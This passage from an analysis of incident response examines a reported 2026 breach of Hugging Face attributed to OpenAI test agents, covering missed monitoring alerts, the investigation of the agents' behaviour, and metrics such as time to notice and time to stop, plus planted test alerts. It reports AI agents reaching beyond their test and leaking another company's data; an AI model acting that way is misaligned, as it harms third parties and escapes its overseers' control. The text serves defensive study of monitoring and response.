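OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI developed the system knowing what had happened, and an alert would have helped only if the team had stopped the test. The rule that staff should pause when in doubt may therefore matter more than the earlier alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed or failed to act on the earlier signals. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

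Most of the dates for alerts and responses come from OpenAI alone. Wijk and colleagues investigated the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI chose, and could not independently check how staff handled the alerts of 27 June and 19 July. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, most of them from a single weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). People can't review events at that rate one by one, so the useful decision was whether to stop the whole test.

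### Measuring delivery

A company can measure its response from the times in its log. The Hugging Face attack shows what the figures might look like:

| Measure | Starts with | Ends with | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | First loss of data | The alert that led to a stop | 8 days 7 hours |
| Time to acknowledge | That alert | Someone taking charge | Not published |
| Time to stop | That alert | The end of the activity | More than 5 hours 34 minutes |
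| Time to inform | First loss of data | Notice to the affected party | About 9 days |

The company has to set the starting points for measuring response times in advance, because they make a large difference to the result. If the count starts from the alert of 27 June, OpenAI took 22 days to begin stopping the tests for good.

Averages can also mislead. If staff stop nine leaks in ten minutes each and the tenth after eight days, the average is over 19 hours and the median is ten minutes, and neither describes the response well. The share of leaks that staff stop before a deadline is more useful, if the deadline comes from the timing rule and reflects how quickly each kind of leak does harm.

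All these measures leave out leaks that nobody has discovered, but planted test events can partly fill this gap. The company should record how many test alerts reach someone with authority to stop the flow, and how long that takes. The test should end with that person stopping a harmless flow, since an acknowledgement proves only that somebody answered the alert.

The tests should come at random times. A 40-hour working week covers less than a quarter of the week's 168 hours, so tests run only during office hours would miss most of the times when an alert might arrive. Even if 20 out of 20 tests succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). It takes 59 successes in a row to show that the rate is below 5%.

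Companies can easily test their contact lists by emailing everyone on them to confirm which systems they look after. Such an email would probably have exposed the gaps in Equifax's list before the company needed to send a real warning.
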